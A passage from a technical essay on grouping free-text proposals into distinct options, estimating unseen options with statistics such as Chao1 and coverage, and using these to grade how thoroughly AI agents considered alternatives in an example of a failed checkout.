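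Trivia answers and ideas such as "use it as a doorstop" are easier to match than proposals, but the best results came from Llama 3.3, a 2024 model.

### Sorting the whole list in one prompt

If the list is short, the grader can give a model the whole list and ask it to sort the options into groups. This avoids conflicts between pairwise judgments because the model doesn't report any. The model still has to decide where to put B, but the grader doesn't see that B could have gone in another group.

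In *Calibrated?*, Testoni and Calixto (2026) used this approach to study whether mentioning a patient's sexual orientation or religion affects language models' medical answers. To measure each model's consistency, they had GPT-5-mini group that model's answers to each open question by clinical meaning. They call the task "inherently underdetermined" because more than one grouping can be valid, depending on the phrasing and the level of abstraction.

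Their prompt tells the model to group answers that recommend the same drug or drug class, and to separate answers that recommend different drugs or drug classes. Ceftriaxone and cefotaxime are different drugs in the same class, so both instructions apply. A grader who asked a model to group proposals with "the same action or strategy" would have the same problem.

Testoni and Calixto argue that their uncertainty measure needs only a reasonable grouping, not a uniquely correct one. That argument is weaker for a reference set, where the number of groups is the result. They also inspected 50 groups to see whether the answers in each were similar, which can reveal false merges but not false splits.

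Tan, Sun and colleagues (2026) provide firmer evidence in *MemBubble*, which studies whether an AI assistant's memory of a user's preferences narrows the range of its answers. For each question, they had the model DeepSeek-V4-Flash group ten answers by functional equivalence in a single call. They chose this over NoveltyBench's pairwise classifier to improve accuracy and avoid the work of comparing answers in pairs.

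Two people sorted 100 of these sets by hand. They agreed with each other at 0.84 on the adjusted Rand index, which compares two groupings pair by pair and corrects for chance. The model agreed with one of them at 0.76 and with the other at 0.79. This is close to human agreement on sets of ten, but it is weak evidence of how the model would do on a list of 100 items.

One example from the paper shows how a single call can miss a difference between answers. The question was to name one musician to represent a country at a diplomatic event. With one type of memory, all ten answers named the guitarist Pat Metheny, but some had him representing the United States and others France. The model compared only the musicians, so it put all ten answers in one group, even though someone organizing the event would want to know which country he was representing.

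Tan and colleagues' prompt also makes the model write a short "core answer" for each group. This step is worth copying because a label such as "Pat Metheny" immediately shows that the model ignored the country.

The output format can also prevent some mistakes. A model that lists the members of each group can leave out a proposal or list it twice. *Retrieval-Augmented Linguistic Calibration* (2026) instead has the model return one group number for each answer, in the original order. If the list has the right length, every answer is in exactly one group.

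### Which method to use

For a small reference set, such as the checkout pool, the grader should judge every pair in both orders and use correlation clustering to produce a draft. A program can then list every set of three proposals whose judgments conflict, so a person needs to read only those sets instead of all 1,140 that twenty proposals make. One proposal often causes several conflicts. If B matches all five rollbacks and the payment revert, it causes five conflicts, and marking B as vague removes them all.

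One-prompt grouping is a useful second check here. The grader can run it ten times, with the proposals in a different order each time, and record how often each pair is grouped together. A person should review the pairs that are grouped together in some runs but not in others.

For a large pool, the grader can filter the pairs with embeddings, have a judge compare the rest, and find the connected components formed by the matches. These components should serve only as a first division. Since no match links two components, the grader can run average linkage within each one separately. The linkage should use the judge's probabilities instead of yes-or-no answers so that the surest matches merge first. This order matters at the start, when every group has one member and a single false match can merge two groups. A person should then read the largest groups, where false merges are likely to collect,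 and a sample of the singletons, which may be false splits.

For a stream of new proposals, MuseScorer's growing list is the best model, with three changes. Each option should have a written definition that a person has approved, rather than whatever wording arrived first. The judge should be able to answer that a proposal matches two options or is too vague to place. Because early decisions affect all later ones, the grader should also regroup the whole pool from time to time and compare the result with the current list. If the list changes, the grader should keep the old version as a record of which options earlier grades were based on.

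## How grouping changes option counts and estimates of missing options

Grouping proposals shows how many different options people and models proposed, and it gives evidence about the options they missed. If 20 proposals turn out to be 20 different options, the next 20 will probably bring many new ones. If they are only six options, most of them proposed several times, there is probably little left to find. Statisticians have formulas for estimating the number of missing options, and most of these depend heavily on how many options came up only once or twice. Grouping errors can easily change those counts.

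The formulas estimate richness, the total number of options that a given way of generating them can produce, including those not yet proposed. A grader who asked database specialists instead of web engineers would be estimating a different total.

### Estimating missing options from repeats

Let n be the number of proposals and k the number of options the grader found in them. Let f1 be the number of options proposed exactly once (the singletons) and f2 the number proposed exactly twice. For the 11 variants in the checkout pool, n = 20, k = 11, f1 = 6 and f2 = 3.

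The oldest of these formulas comes from codebreaking in the Second World War. As Chiu and Chao (2016), in *Estimating and comparing microbial diversity in the presence of sequencing errors*, recount, Alan Turing developed it and let his colleague I. J. Good publish it. It estimates a quantity called coverage:

coverage = 1 − f1/n

Coverage is the probability that the next proposal from the same source will be for an option already in the pool. To see where the formula comes from, suppose a 21st proposal arrives. If it is for a new option, that option is a singleton in the pool of 21. If the order of the proposals doesn't matter, the last one is as likely to be a singleton as any other, so the chance that it is new is the number of singletons divided by 21. Adding one proposal hardly changes the number of singletons, so f1/n is a good approximation. For the checkout variants, f1/n is 6/20,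 so the next proposal has a 30% chance of being a new variant and coverage is 0.70.

Coverage is the total probability of the options in a pool, so a pool can have high coverage and still miss most of the options. Suppose 90% of all suggestions are to roll back the release, and 100 other actions share the remaining 10%. A pool that contains only rollbacks has a true coverage of 90% but includes fewer than 1% of the options.

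Dividing k by the estimated coverage gives a simple estimate of the total:

total = kn / (n − f1)

This treats the share of probability as the share of options, which is correct only if all options are equally likely. The options missing from a pool are usually the unlikely ones, so the estimate tends to be too low.

Another estimate, called Chao1 after the statistician Anne Chao, uses the options seen twice as well:

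Chao1 = k + f1² / (2·f2)

The added term estimates the number of options nobody has proposed, f0. Suppose an option comes up λ times on average in a pool of this size. Under the usual model for rare events (the Poisson distribution), it comes up zero times with probability e^(−λ), once with probability λe^(−λ) and twice with probability λ²e^(−λ)/2. Adding these over all options gives the expected values of f0, f1 and f2. A standard result, the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, says that

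(Σ λe^(−λ))² ≤ (Σ e^(−λ)) × (Σ λ²e^(−λ))

In expected values, f1² ≤ f0 × 2·f2, so f0 is at least f1²/(2·f2). The two sides are equal only if every option has the same λ, so Chao1 is best read as an estimate of the minimum.

| | Variants | Strategies |
|---|---|---|
| Options observed (k) | 11 | 6 |
| Proposed once (f1) | 6 | 1 |
| Proposed twice (f2) | 3 | 2 |
| Coverage | 0.70 | 0.95 |
| kn/(n − f1) | 15.7 | 6.3 |
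| Chao1 | 17 | 6.25 |

Both columns describe the same 20 proposals. A grader who counts variants should keep asking for proposals, because about six variants are missing and three in ten new proposals will probably be for one of them. A grader who counts strategies has little reason to continue. Together, the columns suggest that most of the missing variants are new ways to carry out strategies already on the list.

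The Chao1 minimum can be far below the true number of missing options, as butterfly records from Malaya suggest. The naturalist Alexander Corbet trapped butterflies there for two years and caught 118 species once and 74 species twice. From these counts, Chao1 estimates that he missed at least 118²/(2 × 74) = 94 species. But the version of his data in Ma and Yang (2025), *Nonparametric Inference on Unlabeled Histograms*, also lists 304 species that he never caught. Some of these may have lived where he set no traps, but the gap is large. Ma and Yang's method fits a curve to all the frequencies instead of only the first two. But it also takes the frequencies as given, so grouping errors can still distort a grader's estimate.

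Corbet asked the statistician Ronald Fisher how many new species he would catch in another two years. Orlitsky, Suresh and Wu (2016) explain in *Estimating the number of unseen species* that the answer is the number of species caught once, minus the number caught twice, plus the number caught three times, and so on. For Corbet, 118 − 74 + 44 − 24 + … comes to 75. For the checkout variants, the same calculation gives 6 − 3 + 1 − 0 + 1 = 5, so another 20 proposals should add about five variants. For the strategies, it gives 1 − 2 + 1 − 1 − 1 = −2, an impossible count that shows how unreliable these sums are for a small pool.

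Predicting the next batch is also easier than predicting the total. Orlitsky and his co-authors proved that reliable predictions can extend only to some multiple of the existing sample, and that this multiple grows only with the logarithm of the sample size. To estimate the total, statisticians have to assume that no option is rarer than some known limit, because otherwise there could always be a thousand more options that almost nobody would think of.

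### What one grouping error does to the estimate

Suppose a model judge mistakenly puts two of the five rollback proposals, perhaps "Put yesterday's build back up" and "Redeploy the last version that worked", in separate groups of their own. The count rises by only two, from 11 to 13, but the Chao1 estimate of the total rises by almost seven, from 17 to 13 + 64/6 = 23.7. The estimate rises more because Chao1 squares the number of singletons, which has gone from six to eight.

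Other mistakes have different effects:

| Grouping | k | f1 | f2 | Coverage | kn/(n − f1) | Chao1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 11 | 6 | 3 | 0.70 | 15.7 | 17 |
| Two rollbacks split off, each alone | 13 | 8 | 3 | 0.60 | 21.7 | 23.7 |
| Two rollbacks split off together | 12 | 6 | 4 | 0.70 | 17.1 | 16.5 |
| "Take orders by phone" merged with "Close the checkout" | 10 | 4 | 4 | 0.80 | 12.5 | 12 |
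| All singletons deleted | 5 | 0 | 3 | 1.00 | 5 | 5 |
| Nothing merged | 20 | 20 | 0 | 0 | undefined | 210 |

If the judge splits off the same two rollbacks but groups them together, Chao1 falls slightly because the new group counts as an option seen twice, so a false split doesn't always raise the estimate. Wrongly merging two singletons removes only one option from the list but lowers the estimated total by five. As the previous section explained, no other pairwise judgment will conflict with this error.

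Deleting the singletons makes the pool look complete, whether or not it was. A grader might delete them because an idea only one person had is probably a mistake or a poor idea. That may be a reasonable way to shorten a list, but it makes the estimate of missing options worthless.

When nothing is merged, f2 is zero and the usual formula for Chao1 would divide by zero. The 210 comes from a corrected version:

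k + f1(f1 − 1) / (2(f2 + 1))

Some software uses this version for every sample. It makes little difference in a large sample, but it lowers the estimate for the correctly grouped checkout variants from 17 to 14.75, and the estimate with the two rollbacks split off from 23.7 to 20. For a pool of 20 proposals, choosing between two reasonable versions of the formula changes the estimate about a third as much as the two false splits do. Since the figure of 17 is not reliable, a fair summary would be that perhaps four to six variants are missing, if the grouping is right.

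### False singletons in microbial ecology

Biologists who count microbes have the same problem on a much larger scale. They can't sort bacteria by eye, so they read a stretch of DNA from each one, group similar sequences, and treat each group as a species. An error in copying or reading the DNA produces a sequence that resembles nothing else in the sample and looks like a rare species, much as an unusual wording looks like a rare option.

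In *Alignment and clustering of phylogenetic markers*, White, Navlakha and colleagues (2010) grouped 1,677 sequences from 49 known species using 1,242 combinations of settings, which produced 749 different groupings. None matched the true species exactly. Even with the cut-off fixed at a 1% difference between sequences, the number of groups ranged from 79 to 248, depending on the other settings.

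Chao1 was 67 for the true grouping, already above 49. The researchers had chosen the sequences from a database instead of drawing them at random, so the formula's assumptions didn't hold. Chao1 ranged from 84 to 466 for the computed groupings with cut-offs from 1% to 5%. Two of the groupings had 56 groups each, but their Chao1 values were 116 and 176. Settings from a study of deep-sea microbes gave 96 groups and an estimate of 466, while settings from a study of termites gave 185 groups and a lower estimate, 351. A grader therefore can't judge an estimate by checking that the number of groups looks about right.

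A 5% cut-off matched the true species most closely. Biologists usually approximated species with a cut-off of 1% to 3%, which defined "same" too strictly and produced too many groups.

Chiu and Chao proposed a correction that discards the observed number of singletons and works out what it should have been from the options seen two, three and four times:

corrected f1 = 4·f2² / (3·f3) − f2·f3 / (2·f4)

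The correction assumes that an error rarely produces the same false species twice, so the counts of species seen more than once are more trustworthy than the count of singletons. In virus DNA from pig faeces, 8,025 of 8,833 apparent species were singletons. The correction reduced the number of singletons to 2,831 and lowered Chao1 from 62,057 to 10,261.

Other methods gave very different estimates for the same sample. One program estimated 1,990 species, fewer than the 3,639 that remained in the sample after Chiu and Chao's correction, and another method estimated 846,113. In Chiu and Chao's own simulations, their formula's estimates were close to the true number of singletons in most cases, but too low for small samples in which some species were much more common than others.

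A grader with a small pool can't use the correction. No checkout variant appears exactly four times, so f4 is zero and the formula fails. For the strategies, it gives 4.3 singletons, but there is only one. *A shortcut to sample coverage standardization in metabarcoding data*, a study of insect diversity, adjusts the method because it could produce negative results when data were sparse. Even in a large pool, the assumption behind the method may fail for proposals, because two engineers can easily use the same unusual phrase for a rollback, and a judge that fails to recognize it once will probably do so again.

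The simulations do suggest a warning sign of bad grouping. Chiu and Chao gave each sampled individual a 10% chance of being mistaken for a new species. The number of singletons then kept rising as the sample grew, whereas in a correctly sorted sample it eventually fell because the rare species turned up again. A grader with several hundred proposals can count the singletons after every 50. If the number is still rising when truly new ideas have become rare, the grouping is probably producing false splits.

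Some biologists try to remove the errors before they group anything. According to *Removing Noise From Pyrosequenced Amplicons*, this matters especially for complete linkage, which is more sensitive to noise than average linkage. But *Denoising PCR-amplified metagenome data* points out that any method based on similarity can't separate real diversity from errors when both involve differences of about the same size. Proposals have the same problem, as the rollback embeddings showed earlier.

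Many newer programs make the opposite mistake and delete sequences that occur only once, because most of them are errors. In *Nonparametric richness estimators Chao1 and ACE must not be used*, Deng, Umbach and Neufeld (2024) call the resulting Chao1 values meaningless, and the row with deleted singletons shows why. They recommend broader groups, which small errors affect less, or measures that depend less on singletons, such as the Simpson index.

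Broader groups help with the checkout. All five rollbacks belong to UNDO, so a grader who sorts by strategy and recognizes them as UNDO will get the same result whether or not the variants are correct. The Simpson index helps less. One version of it is 1 divided by the chance that two random draws from the pool, with replacement, give the same option. It is 7.7 for the correct variants and 10.5 with the two rollbacks split off. This 37% rise is about the same as for Chao1, because the false singletons came out of the largest group and the index depends most on large groups.

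### How many product ideas are there?

Kornish and Ulrich's *Opportunity Spaces in Innovation* (2011) is the most thorough study of this problem for written ideas. They collected 1,368 ideas from business and engineering students in five courses. Each course had one brief, such as new businesses that a team could try out in six weeks, or products for college students costing under $50. The students worked separately and typically submitted five ideas, each with a title and a few sentences of description.

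Comparing every pair would have taken about 200,000 judgments, so Kornish and Ulrich gave each rater a list of about 80 ideas. They asked raters to group similar ideas, then mark any subsets that were "identical or essentially identical". The lists overlapped, and each pair appeared together on about four lists on average. The raters used their own idea of similarity and produced 230 sets of groups. One rater grouped 49 ideas as identical, so Kornish and Ulrich left out the largest 5% of the "identical" groups in each set.

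They then counted two ideas as the same if enough of the raters who had seen both agreed. They used two thresholds, 50% and 70%, and described both as arbitrary.

Linking all the matching pairs would have created some strange groups. At the 50% threshold, a chain of matches connected a combined backpack and umbrella to a hands-free coffee sleeve. Kornish and Ulrich therefore looked for the largest clique, a set of ideas that all match one another, counted it as one idea, removed it, and repeated this until only single ideas were left. This puts every idea in exactly one group, though ties have to be broken at random.

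To estimate the total, they used a model from wildlife research, in which a biologist catches fish, releases them and notes how often the same fish comes back. If there are T possible ideas and all are equally likely, the expected number of distinct ideas u among N submissions is

u = T(1 − e^(−N/T))

Kornish and Ulrich solved for T by computer from the known values of N and u. They published T only for the 70% threshold. The last column of the table applies the same formula to their counts at 50%.

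| Ideas for | N | u at 70% | u at 50% | T at 70% | T at 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New ventures | 232 | 220 | 191 | 2,165 | 577 |
| Web-based products | 249 | 238 | 216 | 2,735 | 854 |
| Student products, first course | 290 | 271 | 252 | 2,115 | 1,008 |
| Student products, second course | 286 | 267 | 231 | 2,056 | 645 |
| Classroom technology | 311 | 271 | 216 | 1,103 | 399 |

For the first course on student products, loosening the threshold removes 19 distinct ideas out of 271, or 7%. The estimated total falls by more than half. The reason is that the estimate depends on the number of repeats, N − u, which doubles from 19 to 38. When repeats are rare, the formula is close to

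T ≈ N² / (2(N − u))

so doubling the repeats roughly halves the total. The more varied the ideas are, the fewer repeats there are to work with, and the more each disputed match counts.

The confidence intervals reflect only chance variation in which ideas the students submitted. They are calculated with the definition of "same" held fixed, although changing that definition can change the estimate more. For the same course, the published 95% interval at the 70% threshold runs from 1,333 to 3,333, and the estimate at the 50% threshold is 1,008. The 50% estimate also falls outside the 70% interval in the other four courses.

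The threshold also changes which course has the largest total. Web-based products have the largest at 70%, and the first set of student products has the largest at 50%. Classroom technology has the smallest total at both thresholds, which fits its narrower brief.

Kornish and Ulrich also counted at broader levels. They turned the raters' groups into similarity scores, built a tree by average linkage, and cut it at two heights. At the lower level, ideas in a group share a fairly specific need. A travel jewellery case goes with a compact traveller's kit, but ideas about suitcases form another group. At the higher level, they share only a general category or purpose, such as travel. For the 290 student products:

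| What counts as the same | Groups found | Estimated total | Share found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identical idea (70% of raters) | 271 | 2,334 | 12% |
| Shared need | 147 | 225 | 65% |
| Shared category | 88 | 103 | 85% |

The first total is 2,334 here instead of 2,115 because all three rows allow for some ideas being more popular than others. Saying that the students found an eighth of the ideas available to find is as accurate as saying that they found most of them.

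For the 11 checkout variants, the same model gives a total of 14.9, in line with the other estimates. But it assumes that proposals are independent, and a person rarely submits the same idea twice. Kornish and Ulrich simulated this and found that it made almost no difference, because with thousands of possible ideas, five random ones would hardly ever include a repeat. For the checkout, though, if a quarter of all suggestions are rollbacks, five independent suggestions would include at least two rollbacks 37% of the time. An engineer or a language model asked for five *different* actions won't suggest two rollbacks, so the pool will contain too few repeats and the estimate will be too high. A grader who wants to use these formulas should take one proposal per person, or one from each fresh conversation with a language model.

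The grader also can't judge the value of missing options from an estimate of how many there are. Kornish and Ulrich had the students rate each other's ideas and found no evidence that ideas unlike any others were better. Where they found a relationship, ideas in larger groups got slightly higher ratings. This was an average, so a single missing option can still be the best one.

### Ideas from GPT-4 and a cut-off of 0.8

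Early studies of AI brainstorming replaced the raters with embeddings. In *Prompting Diverse Ideas*, Meincke, Mollick and Terwiesch (2024) asked GPT-4 for student products under $50, the same brief as in two of Kornish and Ulrich's courses. They generated about 1,200 ideas per session and counted an idea as a repeat if its cosine similarity to any earlier idea was at least 0.8. With a basic prompt, 13.8% of the ideas were repeats, and Kornish and Ulrich's formula gave an estimated total of about 3,700. When the prompt had GPT-4 draft a list, revise it to make the ideas bolder and more different, and write the descriptions last, 11.7% were repeats and the estimated total was about 4,700.

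The difference of 1,000 ideas therefore comes from a gap of about two percentage points in the share of repeats, and what counts as a repeat depends on the cut-off. Some of these decisions are close. In the paper's examples, two small clothing repair kits have a similarity of 0.82 and count as one idea. A gel seat cushion and a memory foam seat cushion have a similarity of 0.74 and count as two, although the paper labels the pair "almost identical". Meincke and colleagues warn that another cut-off or embedding model would give different results, and that the totals describe a prompting technique, not everything that is possible.

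The model could also see all its earlier ideas while it wrote new ones, and the more elaborate prompt told it that no two should be the same. The formula gives a higher estimate of the supply of ideas when there are fewer repeats, so some of the extra 1,000 ideas may reflect better avoidance of repeats within a session.

The 3,700 for GPT-4 and the 2,115 for Kornish and Ulrich's students are based on different tests of sameness, so the higher number doesn't mean that GPT-4 had more ideas to draw on. When Meincke and colleagues applied one measure to both, 100 student ideas were more varied (average similarity 0.243) than 100 from GPT-4 with the basic prompt (0.377).

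### Estimating the number of meanings in a model's answers

Research on language models' uncertainty also uses these estimators. Ten answers to the same question may not include every meaning the model could give. When they don't, semantic entropy, the usual measure of spread, will be too low. McCabe and colleagues correct the entropy by estimating the total number of different meanings a model could give, which they call the "semantic alphabet size."

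They start from kn/(n − f1), which has two weaknesses with only ten answers. It returns k if there are no singletons, and it divides by zero if every answer is a singleton. So they combine it with other researchers' "spectral" estimate, which doesn't use groups. That method treats the answers as points in a network and gives each pair a weight, the average probability that one answer entails the other. It then calculates the eigenvalues, λ, of a matrix of those weights (the normalized Laplacian) and adds up max(0, 1 − λ).

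If every pair either certainly matches or certainly doesn't, and the matches form separate groups, the sum is the number of groups. Uncertain matches can give a fractional sum. For two answers that match with probability w, each of which fully entails itself, the sum is 2/(1 + w). This is 2 if they certainly differ, 1 if they certainly match, and about 1.33 if w = 0.5.

The hybrid estimator uses the spectral estimate if all the answers are singletons, and otherwise the larger of the two estimates. McCabe and colleagues tested the corrected entropy on four sets of questions with five models. They used ten answers per question and compared the result with an entropy calculated from 100 answers and the model's own probabilities. The hybrid version had the lowest average squared error in all 20 combinations of question set and model. For Mistral on biomedical questions, for example, the error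 fell from 2.04 without correction to 0.73. The hybrid and one other size estimator were also among the best methods for flagging wrong answers.

This is good evidence that correcting for missing meanings is worthwhile, even with ten answers. It is weaker evidence about the number of meanings, because the test measured entropy and nobody knows the true number. The kn/(n − f1) part also assumes the groups are correct. If a judge splits off two rollbacks, that part rises from 15.7 to 21.7, and the spectral part can't lower the total because the hybrid keeps the larger estimate. The method therefore protects against totals that are too low, but not against the inflated totals that a grader with many false splits produces.

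### Counting without separate groups

All these difficulties start with a yes-or-no decision about whether two proposals are the same. Proposals can instead be treated as partly the same. In *Measuring diversity*, Leinster and Cobbold developed a count that does this for species in ecology, where six species of barnacle would otherwise count as being as diverse as six completely different animals.

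The method needs the share p of proposals for each option, and a similarity Z between 0 and 1 for each pair of options. For each option, the grader adds up the shares of all the options, each multiplied by its similarity to the first. Leinster and Cobbold call the result the option's ordinariness. The effective number of options is

D = (Σ pᵢ · (ordinariness of i)^(q−1))^(1/(1−q))

where q controls how much weight common options get. At q = 0, rare options have the most influence. At q = 2, the formula is simply 1 divided by the average similarity of two random draws.

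Two equally common options with a similarity of 0.5 each have an ordinariness of 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.75, so the count is 1/0.75 ≈ 1.33 for any value of q. With a similarity of 0 the count would be 2, and with a similarity of 1 it would be 1.

In the checkout example, suppose two variants of the same strategy have a similarity of 0.5 and variants of different strategies have a similarity of 0. At q = 0, the pool contains 7.3 effective options, between the six strategies and the 11 variants. The method is also much less sensitive to false splits than an ordinary count. If the judge separates two rollbacks from the other three but gives all of them a similarity of 0.9, the effective count rises by 0.03, while an ordinary count rises by two.

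*Assessing the Geographic Diversity of AI's Platial Representations in Image Generation* (2026) applies this measure to the places that appear in AI-generated images. Allowing for similarity can only lower the count, as it does here from 11 to 7.3. The paper mistakenly states that the ordinary count is always smaller than the similarity-weighted one.

This stability comes with several drawbacks. Someone has to choose the similarities, and there is no obvious reason to prefer 0.5. The checkout has 8.8 effective options with a similarity of 0.2 and 6.4 with 0.8. Someone also has to choose q, and raising it from 0 to 2 lowers the count from 7.3 to 5.3. The formula assumes that the whole community has been counted, so it gives no estimate of missing options.

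The weighted count is also hard to explain. An engineer can check a list of 11 variants for omissions and duplicates, but no list corresponds to a count of 7.3. The grader still needs named groups for a reference set. The weighted count is most useful alongside them, for checking whether a large number of options reflects real variety or many versions of a few ideas.

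## How grouping changes an agent's grade

Suppose two agents, P and Q, each handled the failed checkout and kept a record of the alternatives they considered before acting.

- P considered rolling back the release, switching the feature off, reverting only the payment change, shipping a fix and raising the timeout.
- Q considered rolling back the release, using the backup payment provider, closing the checkout, and finding the cause before changing anything.

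The simplest grade is **option recall**, the share of the reference set that the agent considered:

| Reference set | P | Q |
|---|---|---|
| 11 variants | 5 (45%) | 4 (36%) |
| 6 strategies | 2 (33%) | 4 (67%) |

P gets the better grade if the grader counts variants, and Q gets a much better one if the grader counts strategies. Neither result is a mistake, because the first method rewards P for thinking carefully about the new code and the second rewards Q for looking at more kinds of response.

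A grader might prefer to divide by the estimated number of options that exist, including those nobody named. The previous section estimated 17 variants and 6.25 strategies. With those totals, P scores 29% and Q 24% for variants, while P scores 32% and Q 64% for strategies. Both agents share a denominator, so their ranking can't change, but their scores become less stable. Wrongly splitting off two rollbacks raised the estimate of 17 to 23.7, which would lower P's score to 21%. The estimated totals are better for judging how much both agents may have missed than for grading either one.

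Recall alone rewards an agent for listing everything it can think of. **Precision** is the share of the agent's distinct options that are in the reference set, so it falls when the agent adds nonsense. P and Q both have 100% precision. If P had also proposed deleting the customer database, its precision would be 5/6, or 83%.

**Weighted recall** is the total weight of the options the agent considered, divided by the total weight of the reference set. One possible weight is the number of times people proposed each variant, which gives P 12/20 (60%) and Q 10/20 (50%). But this weighting favours obvious ideas. In the Oklahoma parking problem, 63% of participants suggested a high-rise car park, which was getting publicity in the student newspaper at the time. Only 7% suggested improving local transit, the idea with the highest value.

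A grader can also give every strategy the same weight and divide it equally among its variants. P covers all of UNDO and all of REPAIR, so it scores 2/6, or 33%. Q covers a third of UNDO, half of ROUTE ROUND, half of LIMIT and all of INVESTIGATE, so it scores 2.33/6, or 39%. This is a reasonable compromise if the grader cares about both strategies and variants, and it puts the two agents' scores closer together than either plain count does.

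### Grading by value

All these scores treat a missed option as a loss, even if the agent had a better one. To find out whether the omission could have mattered, the grader needs a value for each variant. Here is an invented set, on a scale from 0 to 100, based only on what the agents could have known:

| Variant | Value | Considered by |
|---|---|---|
| Switch the feature off | 85 | P |
| Roll back the release | 80 | P and Q |
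| Revert only the payment change | 70 | P |
| Use the backup payment provider | 60 | Q |
| Send only 10% of traffic to the new version | 60 | Neither |
| Ship a fix | 50 | P |
| Take orders by phone | 30 | Neither |
| Close the checkout | 20 | Q |
| Compensate the affected customers | 20 | Neither |
| Find the cause before changing anything | 15 | Q |
| Raise the timeout | 10 | P |

The **value shortfall** is the best value in the reference set minus the best value the agent considered. P considered the feature switch, so its shortfall is 0. The best option Q considered was the rollback, so its shortfall is 85 − 80 = 5.

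Exact duplicates don't affect this measure. If Q had described the rollback in three ways, its best value would still be 80, and if the reference set had listed the feature switch twice, its best value would still be 85.

Merging different variants affects an agent's grade. If the grader merges the three UNDO variants and gives the group the value of its best member, Q gets credit for a feature switch it never considered, and its shortfall drops to 0. The shortfall is also 0 if the group gets its average value of 78.3, because UNDO is still the best strategy and both agents considered it. The grader should therefore value each variant separately, even if it counts recall by strategy.

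Using the shortfall still requires judgment, because graders can disagree about the forecasts behind the values. For example, if the rest of the release were worth nothing to the shop, the rollback would be slightly better than the feature switch, and Q would have no shortfall.

The measure also gives no credit for breadth. An agent that considered only the feature switch would have a perfect score, though it would have no good alternative if the feature turned out to be harmless. One way to include breadth is to average the shortfall over several possible causes. Suppose there is a 10% chance that the payment company caused the failures, in which case the backup provider is worth 85 and everything on P's list is worth 10. P's shortfall would then be 75 and Q's would be 0. Averaged over both causes, the shortfall is 0.1 × 75 = 7.5 for P and 0.9 × 5 = 4.5 for Q. Q does better whenever the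 chance that the payment company is the cause is above 1 in 16, provided the agent would learn the cause in time to choose accordingly.

### The Gettys performance score

In the early 1980s, the Oklahoma laboratory developed a grade that combines value with the number of good ideas. The researchers placed everyone's answers on the act tree, and raters assigned values to the actions. As *Ability and Expertise in Act Generation* explains, each branch took the value of its best twig, and each limb took the value of its best branch. The researchers then listed a person's ideas from best to worst, kept a running total of their values, and compared it with the same total for the whole tree. Gettys measured breadth with limbs alone and depth with limbs and branches together.

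The table applies this to P and Q. In the strategy columns, each agent gets the value of the best variant it actually considered.

| Ideas added up | Reference set (variants) | P | Q | Reference set (strategies) | P | Q |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best 1 | 85 | 85 | 80 | 85 | 85 | 80 |
| Best 2 | 165 | 165 | 140 | 145 | 135 | 140 |
| Best 3 | 235 | 235 | 160 | 205 | 135 | 160 |
| Best 4 | 295 | 285 | 175 | 255 | 135 | 175 |

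The value shortfall is the gap between each agent and the reference set in the top row. The level matters again in the lower rows. With four ideas, P reaches 97% of the best possible total for variants, while Q reaches 59%. For strategies, P reaches 53% and Q reaches 69%.

Gettys acknowledged that the running total may not equal the value of having the whole collection. The rollback and the feature switch add up to 165, but the shop gains little from doing both. The total is best read as a measure of how many good ideas someone had.

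On the parking problem, the typical participant suggested about 11 actions, only two or three of which had values above 45, while the tree contained 25 such actions. Participants in a follow-up study guessed that about three good solutions were left to find. If agents also underestimate how many good options they have missed, a grader shouldn't rely on an agent's own estimate of how complete its list is.

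### Matching the agent's list to the reference set

The calculations so far assume that the grader knows which reference options each agent considered. In practice, the agent's list is also free text, so its wording won't match the reference set exactly.

Suppose an agent describes the rollback in three ways and also proposes deleting the customer database. Its recall is 1/11 however the grader matches the proposals, as long as each reference option counts once. Its precision depends on the matching rule:

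| Rule | Precision |
|---|---|
| Several proposals can match the same reference option | 3/4 (75%) |
| Only one proposal can match each reference option | 1/4 (25%) |
| Group the agent's own proposals first, then match the groups | 1/2 (50%) |

Grouping first gives the sensible answer, because the agent had one good idea and one bad one. The grader should use the same definition of sameness for the agent's list and the reference set.

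Hu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Rewarding the Rare*, used many-to-one matching to measure how many human solution methods a language model finds. They collected several written solutions to each of 20 problems from the AIME, an American mathematics competition, and merged solutions that shared a core plan into one method. They then sampled 32 answers per problem from the model and matched each correct answer to a method. Each method counted only once, even if several answers matched it.

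Researchers compared a model before and after training it to vary its strategies. Coverage stayed the same on 16 problems and rose on the other four. On one geometry problem, it rose from two of five methods to all five. With so few methods per problem, counting two methods as one can change coverage a lot. If the researchers had merged the two methods the original model found, its coverage would have been 1/4 instead of 2/5. Merging two of the methods it missed would have given 2/4.

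The opposite case, where one proposal matches several reference options, needs more care. "Roll back and use the backup provider" is no problem, because the grader will already have split it into two proposals. But "Undo the change" is a single vague proposal, and if it could match all three variants of UNDO, an agent would get credit for all of them without naming any.

A one-way test solves this problem. An agent's proposal should earn credit for a reference option if carrying out the proposal would mean carrying out that option. "Roll back one server at a time" earns credit for the rollback, and for UNDO at the strategy level. "Undo the change" earns credit for UNDO but not for reverting the payment change, because someone could undo the change without reverting the payment change. A strict two-way test would wrongly reject the server-by-server rollback for being too detailed.

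Extra detail can still change a proposal's value. "Roll back and restore yesterday's database" includes a rollback, so it earns the recall credit, but restoring the database could also delete 1,656 orders. The grader should value the proposal as written, not give it the rollback's 80 points. For a vague proposal, a cautious grader can use the lowest value among the variants it covers. "Undo the change" would then be worth 70 points, and an agent could never gain by leaving out the details.

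### Good proposals that match nothing

Suppose Q had also proposed sending customers to the shop's mobile app, which still uses the old checkout. Nobody in the pool thought of this, so the new idea would lower Q's precision from 100% to 80% and leave its recall unchanged.

This will happen often with a small pool. At the estimated coverage of 0.70, an agent that drew five proposals from the same sources as the checkout pool would have one or two without a match, even if all five were sensible.

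The grader should give each unmatched proposal to someone who doesn't know which agent made it. If the proposal is a distinct option under the written definition and a reasonable person could have chosen it, the grader can add it to the reference set and recalculate every agent's grade. With the mobile app added, P and Q have each considered five of 12 variants, so they tie at 42%.

The new option can also change the value shortfall. If the mobile app is worth 90, Q's shortfall with the old reference set is 85 − 90 = −5. A negative shortfall means the reference set lacked the best known option. After the update, Q's shortfall is 0 and P's is 5.

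### Duplicates should not change a grade

Repeating an option in different words adds no new idea, so it shouldn't change anyone's grade. Researchers in two other fields have studied similar requirements.

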